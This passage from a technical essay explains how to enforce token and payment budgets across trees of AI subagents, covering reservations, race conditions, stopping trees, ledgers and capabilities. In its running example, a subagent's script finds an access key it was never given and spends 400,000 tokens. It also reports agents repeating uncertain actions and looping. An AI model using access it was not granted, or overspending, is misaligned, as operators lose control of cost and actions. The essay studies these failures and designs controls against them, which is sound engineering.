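where the brackets mean rounding down. It therefore keeps at least about 1/64 for itself. If it tries to pass on more, the network reduces the amount to the maximum instead of refusing the call. Ignoring rounding and other costs, the n-th nested call gets at most

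g × (63/64)ⁿ

At most 20.7% of the original gas can reach the hundredth level, or 207,000 units from a transaction that starts with a million. The proposal also raised the basic charge for a call from 40 to 700 units, which leaves about 172,000 units after a hundred calls.

Buterin estimated that the available gas would run out at a call depth of about 340, well before the old limit of 1,024. That limit still exists, but calls no longer reach it in practice, so an attacker can't use it to make a call that has plenty of gas fail. An earlier version of the rule, quoted in *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021), would have removed the old limit and applied the 63/64 fraction only from a depth of 1,024 onwards.

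*Proposals to adjust memory gas costs* describes the rule as a de facto depth limit that helps restrict memory use. The document criticizes this way of restricting memory use as needlessly complicated and says it burdens ordinary users too much and attackers too little.

Agents would have to keep much more than 1/64. That fraction of 100,000 tokens is about 1,560, which is too few for even one of the script's 2,000-token calls. A parent that keeps 10% has 10,000 tokens left to read its results and write an answer after a child has used up everything else. In a chain where every agent keeps 10% and passes on the rest, the 37th layer is the last to get enough for a 2,000-token call. If every agent keeps 10% but divides the rest equally among three children, each child's quota shrinks from 30,000 tokens in the first layer to 9,000, 2,700 and then 810, so the fourth layer can't make such a call.

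## Reserving before spending, and the race between parallel agents

If software deducts tokens only after each model call, an agent working alone can exceed its quota by at most one call, as in the earlier example that ended at 104,000 tokens. When several agents work in parallel, every call already running can add to the excess.

### How far a tree can overshoot

Many spending limits work by refusing an agent's next request once its recorded spending reaches the limit. The gateway in one commercial product does this, according to its documentation, Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*.

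Let B be the budget, n the largest number of calls that can run at once, and m the most tokens one call can use. If the software admits a new call whenever recorded use is below B, total use stays below

B + n × m

The proof looks at the moment when the software admits the last call of the run:

1. Recorded use is below B at that moment, or the software would have refused the call.
2. All use that isn't yet recorded comes from calls now running. There are at most n of these, including the new one, and each uses at most m tokens.
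3. No call starts later, so the final total is the recorded use plus whatever those calls use, which is less than B + n × m.

Suppose the four agents in the running example share 100,000 tokens and each call uses up to 5,000. Recorded use is 99,000 when all four start a call at the same time. If each call uses its full 5,000, the tree will have used 119,000 tokens, just under the bound of 120,000. Sixteen agents with long histories, whose calls use up to 50,000 tokens each, could use almost 900,000 tokens under the same budget.

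The possible excess doesn't depend on the size of the budget. For those sixteen agents it is 800,000 tokens, which is eight times a budget of 100,000 but only 1.6% of a budget of 50 million. Checking usage afterwards may therefore be good enough for a large budget, but it is a poor way to enforce a subagent's small quota.

The bound also assumes that the software records each call as soon as it ends. If records arrive late, finished calls count towards n until their records appear. If the ledger updates once a minute, a script that makes one 2,000-token call a second can use 120,000 tokens between updates, even though only one call runs at a time. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) warns that the company's project spending limits may not take effect immediately.

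An operator could compensate by stopping new calls at B − n × m. With four agents and 5,000-token calls, new calls would stop at 80,000 tokens, which would keep the total below 100,000. But this sets aside 20,000 tokens even when only one agent is working, and with the sixteen agents above, the stopping point would be below zero.

### Setting aside the maximum first

A reservation sets tokens aside only for calls that are running. To make one, the software needs to know the maximum number of tokens the call could use. It can count or estimate the input tokens before the call. The output length is unknown, but providers let the caller cap it, so the maximum is the input plus this cap.

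*BOSS* (2026), a method for choosing among a model's attempts at a problem within a token budget, issues a call only if the tokens used so far plus the call's maximum fit within the budget. That is enough when calls run one at a time. With parallel calls, the software also has to include those that are still running:

1. Add the input tokens and the output cap to get the new call's maximum, c.
2. Look up S, the settled use of all finished calls, and H, the sum of all open reservations.
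3. If S + H + c ≤ B, add c to H and send the call. Otherwise refuse the call or make it wait.
4. When the call ends, subtract c from H and add the tokens it actually used to S.

S + H never exceeds B. Step 3 checks this before adding anything, and step 4 can't raise the sum because a call uses at most its maximum. The running calls together use at most H, so the tree's total use can't exceed B at any moment.

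Suppose settled use is 85,000 when the four agents each ask for a call of up to 5,000 tokens. Three calls fit and the fourth waits. The first call ends after using 2,000 tokens, which lowers S + H to 97,000. That is still too high for the fourth call to start. When the second call also ends after using 2,000 tokens, the sum falls to 94,000 and the fourth can start.

OpenAI published code for a controller of this kind, with an example that uses invented prices. A support ticket has a budget of 2 cents, and each request has 1,200 input tokens and an output cap of 250. Input tokens have different prices depending on whether the provider has stored them from an earlier call, so the controller prices all of them at the highest rate and reserves 1.46 cents. The first request ends up costing 1 cent. The controller then refuses the second because it might cost 1.46 cents and only 1 cent is left,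 although it would have fit the budget if it had cost the same as the first.

In a tree with hierarchical charging, a reservation has to fit within the budget at every level. *Agent libOS* reserves one call and its maximum tokens before contacting the provider. It also has a preliminary check that rejects operations too large to fit but reserves nothing. On its own, such a check could let two agents pass and then spend the same tokens.

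A call's maximum covers only the model's own tokens. OpenAI's controller leaves out charges for tools that OpenAI runs, such as web search, which can cost money for each search and for related tokens. The controller requires developers to turn off automatic retries, since a retry could add a second charge under a single reservation. If a reply never arrives, the reservation stays in place.

### Two agents read the same balance

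Step 3 works only if the software checks the balance and makes the reservation in one atomic operation, meaning no other reservation can happen in between. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens, settled use is 90,000, and subagents A and C each request a call of up to 8,000.

| Order | What happens | Open reservations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the balance. 90,000 + 8,000 fits. | 0 |
| 2 | C reads the same balance. 90,000 + 8,000 fits. | 0 |
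| 3 | A reserves 8,000 and sends its call. | 8,000 |
| 4 | C reserves 8,000 and sends its call. | 16,000 |

The two calls can take the total to 106,000 tokens. If C had read the balance after A's reservation, it would have found 98,000 already committed and had to wait. This is a race condition, because the result depends on which step happens first.

The ledger may not show the error. If A and C each calculate the new sum of reservations and write it back, both write 8,000 and one reservation disappears. The ledger then shows 98,000 tokens committed, while the calls can use 106,000.

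The usual fix within a single program is a lock, which only one part of the program can hold at a time. An agent takes the lock, checks the balance, makes its reservation and releases the lock before the model call begins. The agents still work in parallel because they wait for one another only while checking and reserving.

The lock in OpenAI's controller works only within a single Python process. Processes that share a budget need a shared store that checks the balance and reserves the amount in one atomic operation. A gateway could do this for every caller, including B's script. If the budget has several levels, the same operation must also cover the balances of all the ancestors.

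This race can happen on a single processor. Many programs run all their subagents in one process and switch to another subagent whenever one is waiting for a model. If each subagent checks the balance, waits several seconds for an answer and only then records what it used, the others can pass the same check while it waits.

### What the Token Budgets catalogue contains

Khan's catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects and have several causes. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to April 2026. The 110 reports include 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

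One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, the largest loss in the catalogue. Another spent $235 in four days with Claude Code. In a third case, a component that used a model to observe an agent's work consumed up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Developers fixed some of the bugs within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it.

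The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects that offered a budget option or had a report of overspending, then searched them for words about spending. The sample also leaves out closed products, projects not in English and those with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without that filter and found qualifying reports in 12. Only one person classified those reports, often from just the title and first comment.

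The figure of 63 also depends on judgement. Two raters agreed closely when they labelled entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainer statements or feature requests, with a Cohen's κ of 0.84 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But the count of confirmed overruns comes from a separate grouping that can't be reproduced from these labels alone.

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by cause.

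| Cause | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or wrong cost figures | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Amplification through storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The two raters agreed only moderately on the causes (κ = 0.44, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.55). They were fairly consistent only about cost figures and media. Some reports fit several causes, and retry loops were hard to separate from delegation fan-out, so another rater might well count more or fewer than 11 entries for fan-out. According to one passage of the paper, Khan reports no agreement figure for the causes, which contradicts the 0.44.

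Those 11 entries concern parents that start several children. Khan describes the typical failure as a race like the one between A and C, in which the developer wrote a check but parallel children could all pass it. In some of the discussions, maintainers recommended a lock.

### A budget that a program cannot copy

A lock protects a budget only if every developer remembers to use it. Khan tries to remove that condition with a Rust library that lets a program pass on a budget but not copy it.

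Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. In Khan's library, every operation takes ownership of the old budget and returns a new one. If a program spends 30 from a budget of 100, it gets back a budget of 70 and can no longer use the budget of 100. Splitting the budget of 100 into 60 and 40 also makes the original unusable. Programming-language researchers call a value affine if a program can use it at most once.

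The compiler guarantees only this bookkeeping. The program enforces the limit as it runs by subtracting each reservation from the remaining budget, and the subtraction fails if the reservation is larger than what remains. Code with permission to create budgets can create extra ones, so the operator must restrict that permission. The guarantee also covers only one process, so it doesn't cover B's script.

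It isn't available to most developers either, because most popular agent frameworks use Python, and none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust. Khan's Python version mainly detects a reused budget at runtime, with support from an experimental checking tool.

### The race experiment

Khan compared a shared counter with these safeguards by having three subagents each call Claude Haiku 4.5 once, at the same time. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent. In the first four rows, each call cost 23 and the software estimated its maximum cost at 31.

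| How the program kept the budget | Budget | Calls admitted | Average spending | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

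Without a lock, all three subagents checked the budget before any had recorded its cost, so the software admitted all three calls and spent 69. The correctly locked Python counter prevented this just as reliably as the Rust versions. Khan claims only that the unsafe program doesn't compile in Rust. Three attempts to write the same mistake all produced compiler errors.

The result is better read as a demonstration of the mechanism than as a failure rate. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated. The unsafe counter overshoots only if the budget is below 69, since otherwise all three calls fit. The last row is weak evidence about overspending because its prompt was so much shorter that each call used only 1 unit, and even three unguarded calls would have stayed far below the budget of 60.

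The safe versions also left money unused. A budget of 60 could cover two calls at 23 each, but the locked counter allowed only one because each call had to reserve 31, and two reservations total 62. If the refused subagents had retried after the first call finished, a second call would have fit, since 23 + 31 is 54. Dividing the budget evenly was worse because each subagent got 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could make a call.

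Khan also compared the library with five other setups on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a 2-cent budget. Three of them (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limited the number of steps or turns, and the other two checked cost after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs, while the Rust library never did. But a four-line Python counter that used the same estimate of each call's maximum cost also stayed within budget in all 30 runs, so for a single agent the benefit comes from reserving, whatever the language. Khan's most independent evidence is a set of 160 runs in which the model's answers varied, with no overspending and no wrongful refusals.

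### What reservations cost

If the provider charges only for actual use, an oversized reservation doesn't add to the bill, but it blocks tokens that other calls could have used in the meantime. Suppose each call in a sequence uses 2,000 tokens but reserves 10,000, and the budget is 100,000. After 46 calls, the agent has used 92,000 tokens and can't reserve another 10,000, so 8,000 go unused. With exact reservations, it could have made 50 calls. If the calls ran in parallel, only ten could start at once instead of 50.

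Khan's default estimate is generous because it counts bytes instead of tokens. Each token of text has at least one byte, so the byte count is an upper limit on the text's tokens, but English text often has about four bytes per token. However, providers can add text of their own, for instance when they expand tool descriptions, so Khan uses a safety margin of 2 for Anthropic's models. The worst undercount in testing was a factor of 1.88, so the margin was barely sufficient.

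Khan puts the default reservation at four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5 times, so a minority of calls had very large reservations. An adaptive estimator lowered the median to about 2.1 times with no added delay. Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) came within about 10% of the actual cost but took an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. That would add three to six minutes to the 200 calls in B's script.

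In a small live test with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the software refused the other 18. At the average cost per task, the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more. When four subagents shared the same budget, they spent 4 cents in total, but one made 11 calls while the others made 6, 4 and 2. Reservations kept the group within its limit but did not give each subagent a fair share.

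Settlement can also undo the protection if the provider reports too little use, because the software then returns tokens that the call spent. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions for each level of underreporting. When reported costs were half the true costs, 666 sessions went over budget, and the average overrun across all sessions was 13.9%. When reported costs were a fifth of the true costs, every session went over budget, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the true bill every three calls reduced the number of sessions over budget in that case to 593 and the average overrun to 22.9%.

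### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer. Providers bill the reasoning tokens as output even when the user can't see them. Khan estimates that they can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text, and argues that they can push a call past its reserved maximum because the output cap doesn't cover them. If that were true, a call with a cap of 1,000 tokens could cost many times its reservation.

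Documentation from mid-2026 contradicts this for two of the main providers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the output cap limits reasoning and visible text together. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the same rule for Claude and states that the model never generates past the cap. A reservation for the input plus the full output cap should therefore still be enough for these models. Other providers may have different rules, so an operator should check them first.

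Khan recommends a separate Anthropic setting, a token budget for thinking, as the main control on reasoning. That is now poor advice. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls this budget "a target rather than a strict cap", and *Adaptive thinking*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects it. The newer effort setting influences how much Claude thinks but doesn't guarantee a number of tokens. Only the cap on total output is firm enough to base a reservation on.

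That cap applies to one request, so the software must make a new reservation for every turn of an agent's loop. When it settles the call, it should use the provider's output total instead of counting the visible text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a call uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so leaving out the reasoning tokens would record only 162.

A low cap keeps reservations small, but the model may reach it while still reasoning, and the user then pays for a call that returns no answer. OpenAI suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjusting with experience. At that setting, a tree with a 100,000-token budget can run at most three calls at once, because four output caps would use the whole budget and leave no room for input. One of the four agents in the running example would have to wait even at the start. Lowering the effort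 setting may allow a smaller cap, but the answers may be worse.

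## Stopping a tree and returning what it did not spend

Reservations keep a tree within its budget, but eventually a new reservation exceeds what is left. The software then has to stop some or all of the tree, preferably without losing useful work. It also has to decide how much of a stopped member's quota the others can safely use.

### Warn, refuse, slow, freeze or kill

An operator can respond to a shrinking balance in several ways, and the mild ones can come before the harsh ones.

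| Response | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agents | Nothing directly | All spending, unless the agents react |
| Refuse new spawns | Growth of the tree | Spending by existing agents and scripts |
| Slow down | Fast spending | Slower spending, up to the same total |
| Freeze | All processes in the group | Model calls already running at the provider |
| Kill | All processes in the group, for good | Model calls already running at the provider |

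A warning uses only a few tokens. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* gets a notice each time it uses another tenth of its allowance, and later an order to finish. Refusing new spawns keeps the tree from starting work it doesn't have the budget to complete, but it wouldn't affect B's script.

Slowing a tree down gives a person time to decide. If 20,000 tokens remain and the tree uses 10,000 a minute, they last two minutes. A rate limit of 1,000 a minute extends that to twenty.

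Freezing suits a run that may get more budget later. On Linux, an operator writes 1 to a group's cgroup.freeze file to stop every process in the group and in all groups below it, and writes 0 to resume them. Frozen processes keep their memory, and if a program was waiting for a model's response, its connection may time out during the freeze. Killing the processes frees their memory but loses any unsaved data. If the run is short only of tokens, the gateway can refuse new model calls and leave the processes running.

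### Do agents keep to a budget they can see?

An agent that knows its remaining budget can plan better, but it may still overspend. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents up to 100 calls to each of two tools, one for searching and one for reading pages. Some agents also had a Budget Tracker, a short text after each tool result listing the calls used and remaining. On BrowseComp, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. That difference is uncertain with only three runs, but accuracy rose for all three models on all three benchmarks.

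Without the tracker, agents tended to stop early. Gemini made only about 14 of its 100 permitted searches per question. When the limit was ten calls per tool, the tracker led it to use more of its budget. The cost rose from 5.2 to 6.8 cents a question, and accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. The paper's headline saving of 31% comes from comparing an agent that had the tracker and a ten-call limit with one that had no tracker and a 100-call limit. The software ended every run when a tool's budget ran out, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would have stopped by itself.

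*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* lets most agents overspend, so it can test whether they stay within a budget. Researchers at Apple and Oxford told two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, their total and remaining budget at every turn. The untrained models struggled to complete tasks within the budget. Training them with penalties for overspending substantially improved compliance and success within the budget, including for budget sizes they hadn't seen in training.

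If an overspending run scores zero, a failing agent loses nothing by carrying on, because a failure within the budget also scores zero. A score of −1 for any overspending gives a failing agent a reason to stop, and it generally produced the best compliance. However, a penalty that grew smoothly with the amount overspent most often produced the most successes within a given budget.

The evidence on larger models concerns how well they predict their resource use. Lin and colleagues recorded runs by five frontier models without a limit, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task environment, the models underestimated their remaining resource use more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, their predictions of feasibility were still above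 70% after 60% of the budget had gone, and they identified the failure only in the last fifth.

The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may predict better. Still, an operator can't rely on an agent to stop in time, so the hard limit has to be in software the agent doesn't control.

### Ending a run that is getting nowhere

Lin and colleagues also tried stopping a run as soon as the model flagged its task as impossible. This saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 100 tasks used equal numbers of tokens and 40 failed, saving half the tokens in the failed runs would cut total use by 20% and lose roughly two to four successes.

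Software can also look for signs that an agent has stopped making progress. Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, describe 147 incidents on their platform for writing software with agents. In one, an agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so no error-based alarm could go off, and the loop ended only when a person killed the run. The platform now reacts after four identical calls.

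A faulty detector can do as much damage as a loop. One of the platform's detectors compared the name of the failing check from one repair round to the next. That name stayed the same no matter how many defects the agent had fixed, so the software declared every such repair stalled in its third round. As a result, one run went from six working components to three. Shaikh and colleagues diagnosed failures in their own system, so the incidents show what can go wrong but not how often it happens elsewhere.

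### Keeping a reserve for the end

An agent that runs out of budget just before it submits its answer may have wasted the whole budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into reusable tools that use few resources, and many ran out before they finished. When the experimenters reran those cases without the cut-off, some agents did substantially better. But 47 of 60 runs still scored clearly below the underlying model answering directly, compared with 48 before, so most of the weak results had other causes.

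A fixed percentage may be too small a reserve, because the last call has to read the agent's history. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens and a history of 30,000, and its final answer may use 2,000. The final call needs up to 32,000 tokens, but an order to finish at nine tenths leaves only 10,000. The software should instead give the order while the unreserved balance still covers

current history + answer cap

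with some margin for the turn in progress. As the history grows, the order has to come earlier.

An agent that saves its work as it goes needs a smaller reserve. If it keeps its findings in a file of 3,000 tokens, a new call can write the answer from that file using about 5,000 tokens. Ordinary calls must not be able to use the reserve, so the gateway could assign it to a separate key that works only after the run begins stopping.

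Tool processes need time as well as tokens to save their work. A supervisor can send them a catchable signal, wait a few seconds, and then kill any that are still running.

### Stopping every descendant

Killing processes one by one is unreliable because a process that is still alive can fork a new one that isn't on the supervisor's list. Linux avoids this race with the file cgroup.kill. Writing 1 to it makes the kernel kill every process in the group and in all groups below it, including processes that are forking at that moment.

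Subagents often share one process, so the kernel can't stop one without stopping the others. The agents' software has to pass a cancellation down the tree from parent to child. Cancellation is usually cooperative. A subagent waiting for a model to respond can stop at once, but one running a long calculation stops only when its code next checks for cancellation.

The order of the steps matters:

1. The software marks the run as stopping, and refuses new subagents and ordinary model calls.
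2. It passes the cancellation from the root to every subagent.
3. It gives agents and tool processes a short time to save their work.
4. The supervisor kills the run's cgroup.
5. The software settles the calls that were still running.

If the software skipped the first step, a subagent that hadn't yet received the cancellation could start another.

Programmers can make cancellation more dependable with structured concurrency, which requires every task started inside a block of code to end before the block does. Python's TaskGroup works this way. If one task in the group fails, Python cancels the others and waits for them all to end before running the code after the block. If B starts two subagents inside such a block, B can't leave the block and report to the root while either is running.

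A parent can also take back unused tokens once the block has ended, because no subagent started inside it can still use them. But this holds only for tasks that the program starts in the block. A script left running in the background needs its own clean-up code or a cgroup, and a task that ignores cancellation will keep its parent waiting until someone kills the process.

Cancelling a model call doesn't necessarily make it free. The provider may already have read the input and written part of the answer, and it may continue for a while after the connection closes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that cancelling a stream of output is no proof of a zero charge. The software should therefore return only

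quota − settled use − open reservations

If B had 30,000 tokens, used 12,000 and has 5,000 reserved for a cancelled call, 13,000 can go back immediately. The reserved 5,000 stay charged until the provider reports what the call used.

Stopping a tree doesn't undo what it did. On Shaikh and colleagues' platform, the software cleaned the workspace between attempts, but one event log was outside that workspace. The log accumulated 21 events over six checks of the same component, and the leftover events made a correct component fail its test.

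### How the root knows that everyone has finished

For tool processes, the kernel records in a cgroup's event file whether the group or any group below it still has a live process. Subagents are harder to track if they run on several machines. The root agent may have no record of its grandchildren, and a request to start a subagent may still be in transit when the root checks whether any agents are still working.

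Distributed systems have long used credit to detect when every process in a tree has finished. The root starts with a credit of 1. Each agent gives part of its credit to any subagent it starts, and a subagent that finishes sends all its credit back to the root. When the root has finished its own work and holds 1 again, no other agent is active.

Suppose the root starts A and B, and B starts a subagent D. Each parent gives away half of what it has.

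| Event | Root | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run begins | 1 | | | |
| The root starts A | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
| The root starts B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | |
| B starts D | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| B finishes | 3/8 | 1/2 | | 1/8 |
| A finishes | 7/8 | | | 1/8 |
| D finishes | 1 | | | |

After A and B finish, the root holds only 7/8 of the credit, which shows that a subagent is still working even though the root has no record of D. The method is correct because the credits always add up to 1 and every active subagent holds some. A request to start a subagent carries that subagent's credit, so the method also counts subagents that haven't started yet.

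Implementations need to represent credit as exact fractions. With floating-point numbers, a credit halved 60 times can vanish when the root adds it to the rest, and the root might conclude too early that every agent has finished. A subagent that crashes never returns its credit, so the root waits for it indefinitely. A supervisor can return the credit instead, but only after confirming that the subagent is dead, and the root must ignore duplicate returns.

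This credit is separate from the token budget. It shows only that the tree's members have stopped. A payment that one of them requested may still be going through.

### Three payments on a budget of two

Zhu and Wang show how a late payment can exceed a budget even when every allocation follows the conservation rule. A coordinator that may make two payments allocates one to worker A and one to worker B.

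1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller waits, assumes that A has died and refunds A's unit.
4. B receives the refunded unit and makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment completes.

That makes three payments on a budget of two. The controller's accounts might still balance, because they show B's two payments and a refund for A. A longer timeout wouldn't help, because the controller still couldn't distinguish a failed request from one whose reply is late.

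Zhu and Wang prevent the third payment by placing every unit of the budget in exactly one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Units in transit are moving from one member to another, and neither can spend them. A reserved unit is set aside for an operation that the software hasn't requested yet. It becomes quarantined just before the software sends the request, because from then on the operation might happen. Committed units have been spent, and forfeited units are ones the operator has given up on.

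With this ledger, the example goes differently.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have one unit each | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's payment completes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A prepares a payment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A sends the request | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The reply gets lost and the timeout passes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B asks for another payment and is refused | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
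| A's receipt arrives late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An uncertain operation stays charged after the timeout. A quarantined unit can leave quarantine in only three ways. With a verified receipt, the system commits the amount spent and returns the rest. With proof that the payment didn't happen and never will, it returns everything. If neither is available, the operator can forfeit the unit.

To prove that a payment did not happen, the software asks the payment gateway to install a fence, which is an instruction to reject the old request if it arrives later. If the gateway had not accepted the request before installing the fence, it can certify that the payment will never occur. The fence does not cancel a payment the gateway has already accepted.

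After a crash, the software can return a reserved unit without checking with the gateway, because its records show that it never released the request for sending. It has to check before returning a quarantined unit, because it may have sent the request. The software therefore records the quarantine before it sends anything. A crash between those two steps can leave a unit quarantined for a payment that never happened, but if the software sent the request first, a crash could leave a payment with no unit charged for it.

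### Why a disconnected branch needs its own share

Suppose one unit is left, nobody owns it, and a network failure separates two branches of the tree. If only one branch receives a request, we want that branch to approve it. But the branches can't communicate, so if both receive requests, both approve and spend the same unit. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this if each branch must be able to spend the shared unit using only local information.

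The solution is to assign each unit of the budget to one branch in advance, so that the total can't exceed the budget even if a branch loses its connection. With a budget of ten payments, the coordinator might give branch A four, give branch B three and keep three. If A loses its connection, it can make up to four payments and must then stop, even if B never uses any of its three.

When two branches share a specialist subagent, the specialist can't add together the balances its two parents report, because both may be reporting the same units. It gets a larger budget only if each parent transfers units to it that no other agent or process holds.

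### What the proofs and tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove, under nine assumptions, that in their model the ledger always balances, software settles each operation at most once, late completions stay covered, and disconnected branches stay within their shares.

Software checkers also examined every reachable state of small models. The main model, with two units of budget and two workers, had 16,592 distinct states and no violation. When the rules were changed to allow a refund after a timeout, the checkers found a failure within five steps. The search covers only models of that size, but it confirms that the timeout refund causes the problem.

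The prototype used two local databases. It ran through ten scenarios with nine forced process kills, and a separate checker found no violations. The tests involved no language model, real payment provider or long-distance network. The prototype didn't transfer budget between branches with separate databases, so only the proofs and the small models support that part. There is no proof that the prototype's code matches the model in every case.

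The strongest assumption is that the gateway is the only route to the payment service, and that it recognizes repeated requests, enforces the maximum charge, rejects requests behind a fence and accurately reports what happened. If a service gives receipts but can't be queried later, a lost receipt may leave the unit charged forever. If the service can charge more than the reserved maximum and reports this only afterwards, no software on the operator's side can guarantee the limit.

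When a model call is lost, the cautious choice is to keep its full reservation charged. This wastes at most the maximum charge for one call, which is usually less than the cost of building a gateway with all these features. For large payments, the features may well be worth having.

### CapLease and database escrow

Agents make lost replies more dangerous because they often retry the action. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) put agents from three model families in situations where they couldn't tell whether an action had worked. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed the same action again.

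| What the agent encountered | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The overall figure is an average over these four situations, so it isn't the rate for ordinary work, where most actions have a clear result.

Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500, and the software issues a permission that works once. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks again. If the software records only that the first permission has been used, it will issue a second one and the user will pay twice.

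Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, counts uses of the user's approval instead. Its ledger stores the action, the confirmation and the number of permitted uses. Each use goes through three states:

1. *Issued* means that the use is available.
2. *Prepared* means that one worker has claimed it and has a fixed key for the request.
3. *Committed* means that the receiver has returned a matching receipt.

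If the reply gets lost, the use stays prepared and the software sends the request again with the same key. If the receiver is idempotent, it recognizes the key and returns the earlier result without spending the resource again.

CapLease blocked all 4,036 repeated proposals. It also passed 12,000 tests in which the experimenters killed and restarted processes, provided the receiver was idempotent, but duplicate effects still occurred with an ordinary receiver. A plain server-side ledger with the same records protected equally well, so the protection comes from lasting records rather than the form of the permission. The checks took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

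The ledger must also detect when two differently written requests would have the same effect. In a test with 324 equivalent pairs, tool-specific rules reduced the share of missed pairs from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 pairs to three.

When the result of an operation is uncertain, CapLease retries the same operation until it receives the result, while Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps the amount charged until the result is known. These approaches are compatible, but CapLease relies on one authoritative ledger, whereas Zhu and Wang's protocol also lets a disconnected branch spend its own share.

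Both build on older ideas from databases. Patrick O'Neil's escrow method, published in 1986, lets several transactions draw on one quantity without locking it. A transaction that sells tickets, for example, first reserves as many as it may need, much as a model call reserves tokens. If the transaction aborts, those tickets become available again.

Later versions gave each copy of a database its own share, so that it could keep selling tickets while disconnected. Zhu and Wang use the same approach for budgets and credit the earlier work. The two differ mainly in what happens after a failure. A database can undo an aborted transaction and return the tickets immediately, but a payment that has left the system can't be undone, so its share of the budget has to stay charged until the result is known.

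## Permissions that carry a budget

B's script could use 400,000 tokens because it found an access key on the machine. Nobody had decided to give it that key, but the script ran under the same user account as the agents, and that account could read the key.

### What a child gets from an account and from its parent

On most computers, permissions belong to user accounts. *Computer security system*, an early patent on an alternative to this, describes the typical rule that any program running under a username may use all of that user's files. If a whole execution tree runs under one account, every member has the same permissions, however narrow its task.

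A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. A program can't use the resource without the reference, no matter who started the program. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes an operating system built entirely on capabilities, which it calls keys. Two keys can name the same object but carry different rights. One might let a program change a file, while a weaker one only lets it read the file.

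In such a system, a child has only the capabilities that its parent passes on. Attenuation means passing on a permission in equal or narrower form, never wider. If every parent follows this rule, then

rights of grandchild ⊆ rights of child ⊆ rights of root

where ⊆ means "contained in". No descendant can have a right that the root lacked, at any depth.

Capabilities also prevent a mistake called the confused deputy. Suppose subagent B can't write to the company's accounts file, but a reporting service can. B asks the service to save a report to that file. If the service relies on its own permissions, it overwrites the accounts. With capabilities, B has to pass the service a reference that permits writing to the destination file, and B has no such reference for the accounts.

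### Rights that a parent can withhold

The right to start subagents, the right to reach a model and the right to run programs can each be a separate capability.

| Right | If the parent withholds it |
|---|---|
| Start subagents | The child has to do all its work itself |
| Call a model | The child's programs can run, but they can't use tokens |
| Run programs | The child can use only the tools that its software provides |
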